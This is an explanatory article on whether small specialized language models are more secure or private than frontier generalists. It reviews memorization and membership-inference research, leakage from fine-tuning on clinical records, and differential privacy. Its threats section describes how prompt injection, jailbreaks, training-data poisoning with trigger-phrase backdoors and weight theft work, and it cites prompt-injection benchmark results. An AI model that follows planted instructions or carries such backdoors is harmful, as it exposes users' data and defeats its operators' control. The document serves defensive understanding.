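# Do smaller specialized models offer security or privacy advantages over frontier generalists?

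## What do small, specialized, secure and private mean here?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An organization that wants to use one, such as a hospital that needs help with clinical notes, can rent access to a frontier generalist, which is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time and usually runs on its developer's servers, where customers reach it over the internet. Or the organization can adapt a much smaller model to the one job and run it on a machine in its own building. Many buyers expect the small specialist to be safer, meaning easier to secure and inspect, and better at keeping patients' or clients' data private. That expectation conflates several properties of a model, and several quite different kinds of attack.

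### Parameters, training and weights

A language model calculates each prediction from the input text using learned numbers called parameters, or weights. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run, study or change the model. Some developers publish this file, and their models, such as Meta's Llama family, are called open-weight. Others keep the file and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to the developer's servers and get text back.

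Pretraining sets most of these values. The developer starts with random numbers, feeds the model a large amount of text and adjusts the parameters after each batch so that the model's predictions come closer to the words that follow. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of training text. Developers scrape much of this text from public sources.

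Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller and usually narrower dataset. It takes far less computing power than the original training, though larger models still need more. *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model* describes a project to draft physicians' letters in radiation oncology. Llama models were available with up to 70 billion parameters, but the researchers tuned versions with 8 and 13 billion because the hospital lacked the computing power for larger ones.

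### Size, breadth and location

Size is the number of parameters, and "small" has no fixed boundary. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers one user quickly enough to be practical. It put most models below ten billion parameters in that category as of 2025. The research firm Gartner also draws the line at ten billion, according to IT Brew's *The security case for small language models*. Other articles use the term more loosely: Computer Weekly's *Early days for small language models and AI at the edge* puts the ceiling at 10 to 15 billion, and ITPro's *Are small language models finally having their moment?* includes gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with roughly 120 billion. Ten billion is a workable convention for now, but it will probably rise as hardware improves.

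A model's breadth depends on both what it learned from and what its owner uses it for, and these can differ. BioMedLM, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Stanford, learned from the biomedical literature in the PubMed database, so its training was narrow from the start. A Llama model that a hospital has fine-tuned on radiology reports is narrow only in its later training, because it starts with the same general pretraining that every other Llama user gets. An application can also confine a generalist to one task through written instructions, without changing its weights.

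Location means whose hardware the model runs on: the user's laptop, a server in the organization's data centre, a rented private cloud, or the developer's machines.

The three tend to go together because a small model is cheaper to specialize and easier to host. But they don't always, as four models from medicine and cybersecurity show.

| Model | Size | Training and task | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
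| Llama 3.2 1B, adapted to write medical notes | 1 billion parameters | General pretraining, then one task | The user's browser |
| DeepSeek-R1 at University Hospital Bonn | 671 billion parameters | General | The hospital's server |
| GPT-4o mini | Marketed as small; OpenAI has not published a count | General | OpenAI's servers |
| Sec-Gemini v1 | Frontier | Adapted to cybersecurity | Google's servers |

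The note-writing model comes closest to what most people picture. Thomas, Mudgal and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,500 pairs of consultation transcripts and structured notes in *Preserving Privacy, Increasing Accessibility, and Reducing Cost* (2025). Fine-tuning reduced the number of notes with major fabrications from 85 to 35 on 140 benchmark conversations. Because the model runs inside the browser, the transcript can stay on the clinician's computer. The training pairs were synthetic and included no real consultations. A larger model wrote them, and an endocrinologist checked the first 20 before the team generated the rest. If a hospital tuned the same model on its own notes, the result would have the same size, task and location, but its training data would contain patients' records. Training on synthetic text can also reduce performance. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight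 models for entity extraction* (2026), a small model fine-tuned on radiology reports matched a leading hosted model, while the synthetic approach did worse.

*Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, describes running a large model, DeepSeek-R1, in Bonn on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte graphics processors. The model would not fit in that memory even at one byte per parameter, so the team used quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits. After a one-week pilot with 22 radiologists, the system became a permanent service for a hospital of more than 10,000 employees, with approval to process non-anonymized patient data. The network isolation works the same way whatever the model, and the team also publishes configurations for small ones.

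GPT-4o mini is the reverse of the Bonn case. *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* used an API only for GPT-4o mini and ran the other models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama, on a local workstation. Whatever GPT-4o mini's size, using it requires sending text off-site.

A specialized model can be very large, as Google's Sec-Gemini v1 shows. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026) describes it as combining the reasoning of Google's Gemini model with the company's threat intelligence and a database of software vulnerabilities. This specializes the model more through added knowledge and tools than through retraining. If a developer offers a fine-tuning API, customers can also specialize a large hosted model by retraining it. They upload examples of their task, and the developer's machines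 adjust the weights.

### Threats to privacy

Here, a system is private if it does not leak information about people and organizations, and secure if outsiders cannot make it misbehave or steal it. NIST classifies attackers by what they can access: the training data, the query interface, the documents a model processes while working, or the model's parameters.

**Leakage of training data** harms the people whose records were used in training, who may never have used the model. The attacker can be any user with query access, or anyone who has downloaded the weights. They may try to make the model output passages it memorized (extraction), or work out whether a particular record was in the training set (membership inference). Membership alone can be sensitive if, for example, the set consists of patients at one clinic. To reduce this risk, developers can train with differential privacy, which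 mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the result, or build a small model by distillation, training it on a larger model's outputs instead of the original text.

**Exposure of users' queries** harms the people who typed them or are mentioned in them. The adversary needs access to the network connection or the stored conversations, and may never interact with the model. It could be the company running the server, a curious employee, or an intruder who gets into the logs. Moving a model in-house changes who could see the queries, but some people still could. Nowak and colleagues point out that when a hospital does this, chat histories, prompts and server logs become internal data that it must protect.

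### Threats to security

**Manipulated inputs** are messages that an attacker has reworded, encoded or extended with a carefully chosen string so that a filter misclassifies them or a chatbot drops its restrictions (a jailbreak). The attacker only needs to be able to send the model text, but having the weights helps a good deal, because the attacker can then calculate which changes to the text push the model toward the output they want.

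**Prompt injection** requires no access to the model. The attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document and waits for a model to read them. This works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, and nothing reliably separates the two. (NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and uses "direct" for instructions that the user types in.) What the attacker gains depends on what the model can do. An assistant with access to a mailbox, for example, can forward its contents, which turns a security failure into a privacy failure. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that practitioners surveyed by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranked prompt injection as the top risk for the third year running. It would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone.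 OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent it, so that fewer successful attacks reach the public databases.

**Poisoning** corrupts a model before anyone uses it. An attacker who controls a little of the training data inserts examples that teach the model a hidden behaviour, often a backdoor that stays inactive until a trigger phrase appears. For web-scale datasets, this can be as simple as buying an expired domain that a published list of training pages still points to. An attacker can also release a poisoned model for others to build on. NIST cites research in which such backdoors survived later fine-tuning.

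**Theft of weights** usually means that an ordinary intruder or an insider copies the model file from storage. A slower method is model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs information about the model from its answers to many queries. The original weights of a published model like Llama are already public, but a version fine-tuned on confidential records can put those records at risk if it is stolen. A thief who has the file can try to extract them offline, with unlimited attempts and no monitoring.

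### The case for small specialists

Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA make the general case for using small models in agents, programs in which a model carries out a task by calling other software. An agent mostly uses its model for a few repetitive jobs, such as filling in a command in a fixed format, so much of a generalist's range goes unused. They argue that a small model fine-tuned for those jobs would be enough, with larger models kept for open-ended reasoning. They put the cost of serving a model with 7 billion parameters at a tenth to a thirtieth of that for one with 70 to 175 billion. They also estimate that specialists could reliably handle about 40%, 60% and 70% of the model calls in three open-source agents, though they did not swap the models to test this.

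The paper says little about security. It says that running models locally gives "stronger data control", but its other arguments are about cost and fit. Its method for building a specialized model even starts with logging an agent's calls to gather 10,000 to 100,000 training examples, and it warns that sensitive details left in those logs could leak from one user's account to another's.

Others have taken the argument further. Levi and colleagues, who built specialized cybersecurity models at IBM, say that many enterprises cannot send sensitive security data to outside services and so need models on their own premises. IT Brew reported that the Gartner analyst Birgi Tamersoy, speaking at a webinar in September 2024, called "true local hosting" the primary advantage and added that a buyer can know exactly what data a model like BioMedLM was trained on. In Computer Weekly's *Why SLMs could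 be a big deal for businesses*, Saman Nasrolahi of the investment firm InMotion Ventures argues that small models keep data on site and so shrink the attack surface, the points where an attacker can get in or get data out. In Computer Weekly's *Smaller, safer AI models may be key to unlocking business value*, Joel Carusone of the software company NinjaOne writes that small models are "more easily audited, governed, and isolated" and need fewer permissions. ITPro goes further, claiming "no risk of a security breach" because nothing travels to the cloud.

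None of these claims is backed by a test against an attacker, and they depend on different variables. Tamersoy's point about hosting and the points from Nasrolahi and ITPro are about where the model runs. The point about BioMedLM is about the breadth of the training data, and Carusone's permissions belong to the task and the software around the model. In most of them, a smaller parameter count matters only because it makes something else easier.

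### The case for frontier generalists

The opposing argument is that a model with better reading comprehension should be better at recognizing an instruction planted in a supplier's invoice. Frontier developers also have more money to spend on security. They can pay people to attack their models, train on the attacks that worked and repeat this for every release, spreading the expense over many customers. A hospital that fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model has no comparable budget, and its model inherits whatever resistance the original had.

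Belcak and colleagues consider a general version of this view, that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation on any language task. They answer that fine-tuning the small model, or letting it reason for longer, can make it reliable enough on a narrow job. That may well be right for ordinary work, but they do not address attackers, who can choose inputs that look nothing like that job.

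OpenClaw, a platform for AI agents, warns in its documentation that "smaller/cheaper models are more susceptible to tool misuse and instruction hijacking", and tells users to choose a latest-generation model. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Its Opus 5 then did better. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. These figures compare one company's large models with each other, so they cannot be used to separate the effect of scale from that of training.

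Critics also dispute that small models are easier to contain. Carusone recommends chaining several of them so that a fault in one doesn't spread to the others. Semiconductor Engineering's *Small Language Models Create New Security Risks* quotes an engineer on how hard it has become to coordinate so many task-specific models, and warns that their interactions, within and between devices, widen the attack surface in unpredictable ways. A small specialist also usually begins as somebody else's open-weight model, so its owner depends on a supplier's training data, and attackers can test attacks on the published original. Frontier models share some of this last risk, as NIST notes that some hostile strings developed on open-weight models also work against closed ones.

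## Does a smaller model leak less of its training data?

A model with fewer parameters has less capacity to memorize specific passages of text, so it should leak less of its training data. Experiments mostly support this when the models are trained on the same data. But specialized models and frontier generalists are trained on different data, and the size of the dataset and how often each record appears during training can affect leakage more than the number of parameters does.

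### How researchers measure leakage

Researchers can't read memorized text directly off a model's weights, so they infer it from the model's behavior. The usual extraction test comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). The tester gives the model the opening of a passage from its training data and lets it continue by choosing the most likely token at each step. The passage counts as extractable if the next 50 tokens (about 25 words) match the original exactly. A high score doesn't mean that any user could get the text out, because a stranger usually wouldn't have the opening of the passage. The test can also miss text that a cleverer prompt might release.

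In membership inference, the attacker already has a complete record and wants to know whether it is a member of the training data. In the simplest version, the attacker computes the model's loss on the record, which is lower when the model predicts the text better, and answers "yes" if the loss is below a cutoff. This works because models tend to be better at predicting text they were trained on. Researchers mainly score these attacks by F1 or AUC. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of members that the attack identifies. AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. In the experiments below, 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect attack on either scale.

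A model can reveal that a record was in its training data even when the record itself is very hard to extract. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested a model with 140 million parameters using a much stronger attack called LiRA. The attacker first trains many reference models, some with a given record and some without, to learn how the record's presence changes the loss. Of the 1,000 records that the attack most confidently labelled as members of the training data, 713 were members. Yet the team could not extract any of them with meaningful probability, and even the easiest would take an attacker about 230,000 attempts.

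### Size, repetition and dilution

Carlini and colleagues tested four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the same 825-gigabyte public collection of text. Each tenfold increase in size added 19 percentage points to the share of passages they could extract. The share itself means little, because they deliberately chose a sample rich in repeated passages. To check that the larger models weren't just better at guessing, they gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages correctly, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

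In the same experiments, passages were also easier to extract when they occurred more often in the training data or when the model was given a longer opening. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of passages when given an opening of 50 tokens and 65% when given 450.

Newer models show the same effect of size. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compares Llama-type models with 1 and 3 billion parameters trained under the same conditions. The smaller models reproduced less of their training text, and their exact matches were too rare for a stable comparison. In *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), larger models in the Pythia family memorized faster on a fixed amount of data.

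In a corpus gathered from the web, though, text that appears 500 times may also be simpler or more widely discussed than text that appears once. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, removed this problem by planting the sensitive text themselves. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on either 100 or 500 billion tokens, and inserted invented biographies, chat logs, court cases, book passages and test questions. They randomly chose which texts to insert and whether each appeared 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The planted text made up less than 0.1% of even the smaller corpus.

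On the same corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized more than the 1-billion one at each level of repetition, and the effect became measurable after fewer copies. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the planted texts less well than one trained on 100 billion, although both were trained on those texts the same number of times. Wei and colleagues call this effect dilution, meaning that a password that appears once in a small corpus is more at risk than the same password in a large one. The experiment compared only two model sizes and two corpora, so it shows the direction of both effects but not how much additional text would offset a given increase in model size.

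Repetition had the largest effect. Against the larger model trained on the larger corpus, the best membership attack scored an AUC of 0.57 on biographies that appeared once, 0.69 on those that appeared four times, 0.90 for sixteen times and 1.0 for sixty-four. An attacker could still recover the personal details when the team trained models on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. This is a concern for hospitals, whose files repeat a patient's details across many letters.

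How much a model memorizes also depends on when in training it sees the data. When Wei and colleagues planted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten them. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread throughout. Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers to put sensitive data early in training and surround it with plenty of other text. Fine-tuning on private records does the opposite, because the records come last and in a small dataset of their own.

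### How much data per parameter?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, come closer to measuring how much a model can memorize per parameter. They first tested how much a model can store by training GPT-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of random tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so a 64-token sequence carries 704 bits. The sequences have no pattern to learn, so if a trained model can be used to encode one in fewer than 704 bits, the saving must come from memorization.

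The total saving grew with the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that rate holds for larger models, a model with one billion parameters can store about 450 megabytes, and one with 8 billion can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter raised the capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

With real text, a model first fills this capacity with particulars. Once the dataset outgrows the capacity, the model has to rely more on patterns that many examples share, and it retains less about each one. What matters for an average record is therefore the ratio of data to parameters. Morris and colleagues fitted a curve for the simple loss-based attack and then tested its predictions on two larger models:

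| Parameters | 64-token training examples | Examples per parameter | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 0.012 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 0.049 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 124 million | 13.6 million | 0.110 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1.56 billion | 18.9 million | 0.012 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1.56 billion | 76.8 million | 0.049 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.56 billion | 171 million | 0.110 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

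The first and last rows matter most to anyone choosing a small specialist. The model with 124 million parameters, trained on 1.5 million examples, was almost completely exposed to this attack, while a model twelve times its size, trained on 171 million examples, was nearly safe from it.

The predictions follow from the formula

F1 = ½ × (1 + 1.34 × σ(−33.14 × (r − 0.034)))

where r is the number of 64-token examples per parameter and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a curve that climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. (The August 2025 version of the paper prints the constants in other positions, where they make larger models look safer, against its own data. Arranged as here, they reproduce every prediction in the table.)

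Suppose a developer has 10 million examples, or 640 million tokens. For a model with a billion parameters, r is 0.01, the expression inside σ is about 0.80, σ is 0.69, and the predicted F1 is 0.96. For a model with 100 million parameters, r is 0.1, σ falls to 0.10, and the predicted F1 is 0.57. The smaller model is therefore nearly safe when trained on the same data, while the larger one is highly vulnerable. But if the smaller model is trained on only 1 million examples, r returns to 0.01 and F1 to 0.96, which cancels the benefit of its smaller size.

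The formula describes models trained from scratch on text from which Morris and colleagues had carefully removed duplicates, so it can't be applied directly to a pretrained model that someone fine-tunes. It also predicts the average result of a weak attack, which doesn't show how exposed unusual records are. In one of their models, the most strongly memorized examples were those with the rarest words, mostly in languages other than English. The model could complete one Japanese sequence from its first token. A model may memorize a clinical letter about a rare disease for a similar reason.

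Hayes and colleagues used a stronger attack, LiRA, and found no steady trend by size when larger models got proportionally more training data. They trained each model for one pass over a dataset of about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio at which Morris and colleagues' formula predicts that an attack will do no better than guessing. LiRA did do better, with an AUC of 0.59 for 10 million parameters, 0.70 for 85 million, 0.55 for 489 million and 0.55 for a billion. When they instead trained every model on the same 8.3 million examples, the attack's success rose consistently with size, as in the other equal-data experiments.

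They also found that training on the same data more than once raised the risk. A model with 44 million parameters scored 0.62 after one pass over its dataset and 0.74 after two passes over half as much data. For the 140-million-parameter model, ten passes raised the score from 0.57 to 0.80. After a single pass, risk was highest at around a million examples. It was lower for much larger datasets and also for much smaller ones, perhaps because one pass over very few examples barely trains the model. However, people who fine-tune on small datasets usually make several passes.

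### Memorizing and guessing

Larger models are also better at predicting text they have never seen, and an extraction test can wrongly count these predictions as memorized. For example, a model can continue "special prosecutor" with "Leon Jaworski", who led the Watergate investigation, without having memorized any particular article. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) compares how likely an ending is after its real opening with how likely it is after thousands of unrelated openings from the training data. If the ending is also likely after the unrelated openings, it doesn't count as memorized.

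By this standard, in the largest OPT and Llama models examined, 55% to 90% of the sequences that the usual test would call memorized were merely common. This error was worst for short names. Larger models still memorized more sequences, but those sequences made up a smaller share of what the models reproduced. So extraction counts exaggerate memorization in large models, but they are right that it increases with model size.

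*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the same problem with text that a model could not have memorized. The researchers prompted OLMo 2, a 32-billion-parameter open model, with passages from Wikipedia entries dated before and after its training cutoff. When the endings were 10 tokens long, the model reproduced them for 7.5% of the older passages. The newer passages implied a false-positive rate of 1.8%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent leakage was ordinary prediction. When the endings were 50 tokens long, the model reproduced them for 0.74% of the older passages and almost none of the newer ones. The long-passage results from Carlini and colleagues are therefore reasonably reliable, but a count of leaked surnames needs a comparison with a model that was not trained on them.

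Researchers disagree about how far to take this correction. Morris and colleagues found that, once their training set was large enough, their models completed unseen passages about as often as training passages, and concluded that all the remaining extraction was generalization. Cooper and colleagues object that supposedly unseen text often contains near-copies of training text. They add that one type of prompt may reveal memorization that another misses.

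Their own results also show that a model can memorize much more than an attacker could realistically extract. Llama 3.1 70B gave passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than any comparable passage in a newer book by the same author. An attacker with 100,000 attempts could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word. Limiting queries therefore protects much of the memorized text, as long as nobody copies the weights.

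### Models in actual use

Google's audits of its own models suggest that the way a company trains a model can affect memorization more than the model's size does. According to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the open-weight Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters had nearly the same memorization rates, and only the 1-billion version had a lower rate. All of them memorized far less than Google's earlier models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company's report on its much larger hosted models, also describes a sharp fall from earlier generations. In both audits, an automated tool found no personal information in the memorized output, although rare cases could have fallen below the detection threshold. Google also released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy, and detected no memorized text in it.

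A model with a low average leak rate can still leak long stretches of particular works. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered long passages of copyrighted books from four 2025 commercial models. They extracted two books almost in full from one model, though most attempts produced far less. Famous books probably appear many times in web-scale data, both in full and in quotation. The Hubble experiments suggest that a private person mentioned once among trillions of tokens is at much less risk.

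### Fine-tuning on personal records

The evidence so far mostly concerns pretraining, in which a model may see each document only once. According to research reviewed in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), fine-tuned models are considerably more vulnerable to membership inference because their datasets are far smaller and training often passes over them several times. Attacks on large pretrained models often do little better than chance. The paper also cites work suggesting that LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters, may reduce memorization.

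In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) used a version of LoRA to fine-tune models on real clinical records. Their main dataset was 26,306 German discharge summaries from a university hospital in Munich. They trained seven models to draft a follow-up plan from the rest of each summary, a task that doesn't require writing anyone's name. They then simulated an attacker who has an anonymized copy of the records and wants to recover the missing names, by giving each model the 50 tokens before a name and looking at what it wrote next.

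The first pair of columns below shows how often the model gave the correct name. The second pair counts every name from the dataset that appeared in its output, correct or not.

| Model | Correct name, before tuning | Correct name, after tuning | Any name from the records, before | Any name from the records, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 1 | 1,940 | 1,604 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 6 | 945 | 4,803 |
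| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 8 | 1,781 | 5,469 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4 | 3 | 1,406 | 1,539 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12 | 19 | 1,234 | 499 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51 | 40 | 1,183 | 1,437 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3 | 7 | 3,272 | 9,185 |

Within the Llama and Gemma families, larger models gave more correct names. But they also did so before they were fine-tuned on the hospital's records, and of the four largest counts, all but Gemma 3 4B's fell or stayed the same afterwards.

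 Much of that column therefore probably reflects good guessing from context.

The models rank differently on the looser count. Qwen3 1.7B, one of the smallest, produced nearly three times as many names from the records after fine-tuning as before. Its output included 4,626 different names, compared with 310 for Llama 3.1 8B, which mostly repeated the same few. When the researchers also supplied the first letter of each name, Llama 3.2 3B produced far more names than Llama 3.1 8B. In this experiment, model family could matter more than a severalfold difference in size, and a hospital would have had to test the model it meant to use to find this out.

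Two further results complicate the lessons from pretraining. A name's frequency in the summaries explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often it leaked. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the team raised the learning rate about tenfold. Szep and colleagues suspect that the text around a name and the name's usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency. They also found much less leakage from a second dataset of 2,553 pathology reports, which they attribute to its size and its smaller number of names. Even if a small dataset exposes each record more, it may contain fewer names to leak.

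### What a specialist's small dataset changes

An organization training on a fixed set of private records can expect a smaller model to retain less of them, other things being equal. Most of the controlled experiments make this comparison, and their results largely agree.

The choice between a small specialist and a frontier generalist is a different comparison. Unless its developer has somehow obtained the hospital's records, the generalist has none of them to memorize. Its leaks harm authors and people whose details are on the web. Fine-tuning a specialist on patients' letters creates a risk to those patients that did not exist before, and the specialist still carries whatever its original developer's data left in the weights. (A student distilled from a larger model can inherit some memorized text as well.)

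The organization also can't easily remove the risk by choosing a smaller model. A million 64-token examples would be a large collection for a single clinic. For a model trained from scratch on that collection, Morris and colleagues' formula puts the average record near safety, at an F1 of 0.55, only if the model has about 9 million parameters. That is less than a hundredth the size of the smallest Llama in the table above. Every practical small language model is large relative to such a dataset, so the risk depends more on how narrow the training data is than on the parameter count. Where the model runs affects who can attempt an attack, but not what the weights contain.

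Training on the records fewer times should reduce leakage. Mixing them with a large amount of other text might also help, although Wei and colleagues tested this only in pretraining. A specialist model trained only on published text, such as BioMedLM, avoids most of the problem because anyone can already look up the training data it may repeat.

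## Does training from scratch with differential privacy favour small models?

Unlike those precautions, differential privacy (DP) limits leakage by an amount developers can calculate before anyone attacks the model. When they apply DP from the first step of pretraining, the best model they can train on a given budget is usually much smaller than it would be without DP, although the strength of the guarantee does not depend on the number of parameters.

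### What ε and δ mean

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains a particular record. Training involves random choices, so an algorithm A could produce many different models from either dataset. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set O of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. O can be any outcome someone might worry about, such as "the finished model completes this sentence with the patient's name". When ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so the probability of that outcome with the record included is at most about 7.4 times its probability without the record, plus δ, which developers set to a tiny number.

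This limit is looser than it may sound. If an attacker knows that a record had a 50% chance of being in the training data, ε = 2 still allows the best possible attack to guess correctly whether it was included up to 88% of the time. But the guarantee covers even the most unusual record in the dataset, and it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It also holds if the developer publishes the weights, because no calculation on the finished model can weaken it.

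*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves that whether DP prevents extraction depends on how easily the attacker could have guessed the secret without the model. An attacker with 1,000 guesses at a random nine-digit number has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it without the model. With a model trained at ε = 2, the chance is at most 7.4 in a million (leaving δ aside). But if the attacker could already guess a patient's diagnosis with 10% probability, the limit is 74%, which is little protection.

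### How DP-SGD works

The standard way to train a neural network with DP is DP-SGD. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, set out the procedure, which repeats these steps for every update of the model:

1. Select a random batch of training examples.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each example. A gradient is a list with one number per parameter, showing how a change in that parameter would affect the model's error on the example.
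3. Clip each gradient. Its length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If the length exceeds a limit C, shrink the whole list until its length equals C.
4. Add the clipped gradients together. Then add an independent random number to each entry of the total, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ × C. The number σ is called the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by the batch size and use the result to adjust the parameters.

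Clipping prevents any example from changing the total by more than C, so the developer knows how much noise will hide any one example's presence. Without clipping, a very unusual example could have a gradient large enough to be detected despite any fixed amount of noise.

Each update still reveals a little, and these leaks add up over training. Developers use accounting software to find the σ that keeps the total within the chosen ε. Selecting batches at random reduces the leakage, because an attacker can't tell which updates used a given record.

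### Why larger models get more noise

The noise has one component for each parameter. If a model has d parameters, the combined length of d independent random numbers is about √d times their standard deviation. After step 5 divides by the batch size B, the noise compares with the clipping limit as follows:

noise length ÷ C ≈ σ × √d ÷ B

The average of the clipped gradients carries the useful signal, and its length is at most C however many parameters the model has. But with σ and B fixed, a model with 100 times as many parameters gets noise ten times as long.

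*VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an average batch of 517,989 sequences for Google's one-billion-parameter model. The square root of a billion is about 31,623, so the noise length is 0.614 × 31,623 ÷ 517,989, or about 0.04 times the clipping limit. With the same multiplier and a batch of 1,024, it would be 19 times the limit. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes.

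| Parameters | Noise length ÷ clipping limit, batch of 1,024 | Noise length ÷ clipping limit, batch of 517,989 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.9 | 0.004 |
| 100 million | 6.0 | 0.01 |
| 1 billion | 19 | 0.04 |
| 10 billion | 60 | 0.12 |
| 100 billion | 190 | 0.38 |

The two columns have the same σ but not the same ε. For a given number of updates, smaller batches use each record less often, so a developer could lower σ somewhat and keep the same guarantee. Ertan and van Dijk show that there is a limit to this. For one pass over a dataset divided into M batches, σ must be at least

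1 ÷ √(2 ln M)

If σ is below the minimum, a worst-case attacker who sees every noisy update can do much better than chance. The attacker's false positive and false negative rates, which add up to 1 under pure guessing, can add up to about 0.55. VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, or 12.4 million batches of 1,024, so the minimum σ is about 0.17. For a model with a billion parameters, the noise would still be more than five times as long as the clipping limit. The developer would need larger batches or a smaller model.

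Reaching this minimum doesn't by itself give good privacy. For a dataset of 50,000 images in batches of 128, Ertan and van Dijk calculated that ε would be at least 19.5 after one pass and 103.7 after ten. The noise also cut the model's accuracy after ten passes from 80.1% to 40.4%. With batches of 512, the private model reached 59.8%, even though the minimum σ was slightly higher.

These experiments may overstate the harm from adding noise, because all the training settings except the clipping limit were chosen for noise-free training. The attacker in the proof also sees more than someone who downloads only the finished model. Ertan and van Dijk say that their result does not make private learning infeasible. VaultGemma's multiplier is nearly three times the minimum for its number of batches. The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so it applies to small models as well.

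Noise length is only a rough guide to how much harder training becomes, because the noise is spread over every direction in which the parameters could move, while the useful signal is concentrated in a few. In *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) measure the noise in each layer by its largest effect in any single direction. Making every layer four times as wide gives each one sixteen times as many parameters and noise four times as long, but by this measure the noise only doubles. Doubling the batch at the same σ would cancel the increase. Wang and colleagues also point out that a model can still learn something useful when the noise is larger than the signal.

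*How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (Gaponov, Malinovsky et al., 2026) gives a bound on how far private training can remain from a solution. The bound's privacy term depends on √d ÷ (nε), where d is the number of parameters, n is the number of training examples, and a larger ε means weaker privacy. To keep that term the same for a model with 100 times as many parameters, a developer needs ten times as many examples or a tenfold larger ε. In experiments with an image classifier and a 30-million-parameter language model, the best batch size was 10 to 100 times larger with privacy than without it. For the language model, the best optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, depended on the batch size.

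### How small is the best private model?

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to divide it between a larger model and more training text. For training without differential privacy, a common rule is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) works out the best division for private training.

They trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, using batches of 1,024 sequences. They trained with 18 levels of noise and with none, and recorded how well each model predicted the missing words. They used these measurements to estimate results for other combinations of model size, batch size and training length. Accounting software calculated the noise each combination needed for a chosen ε.

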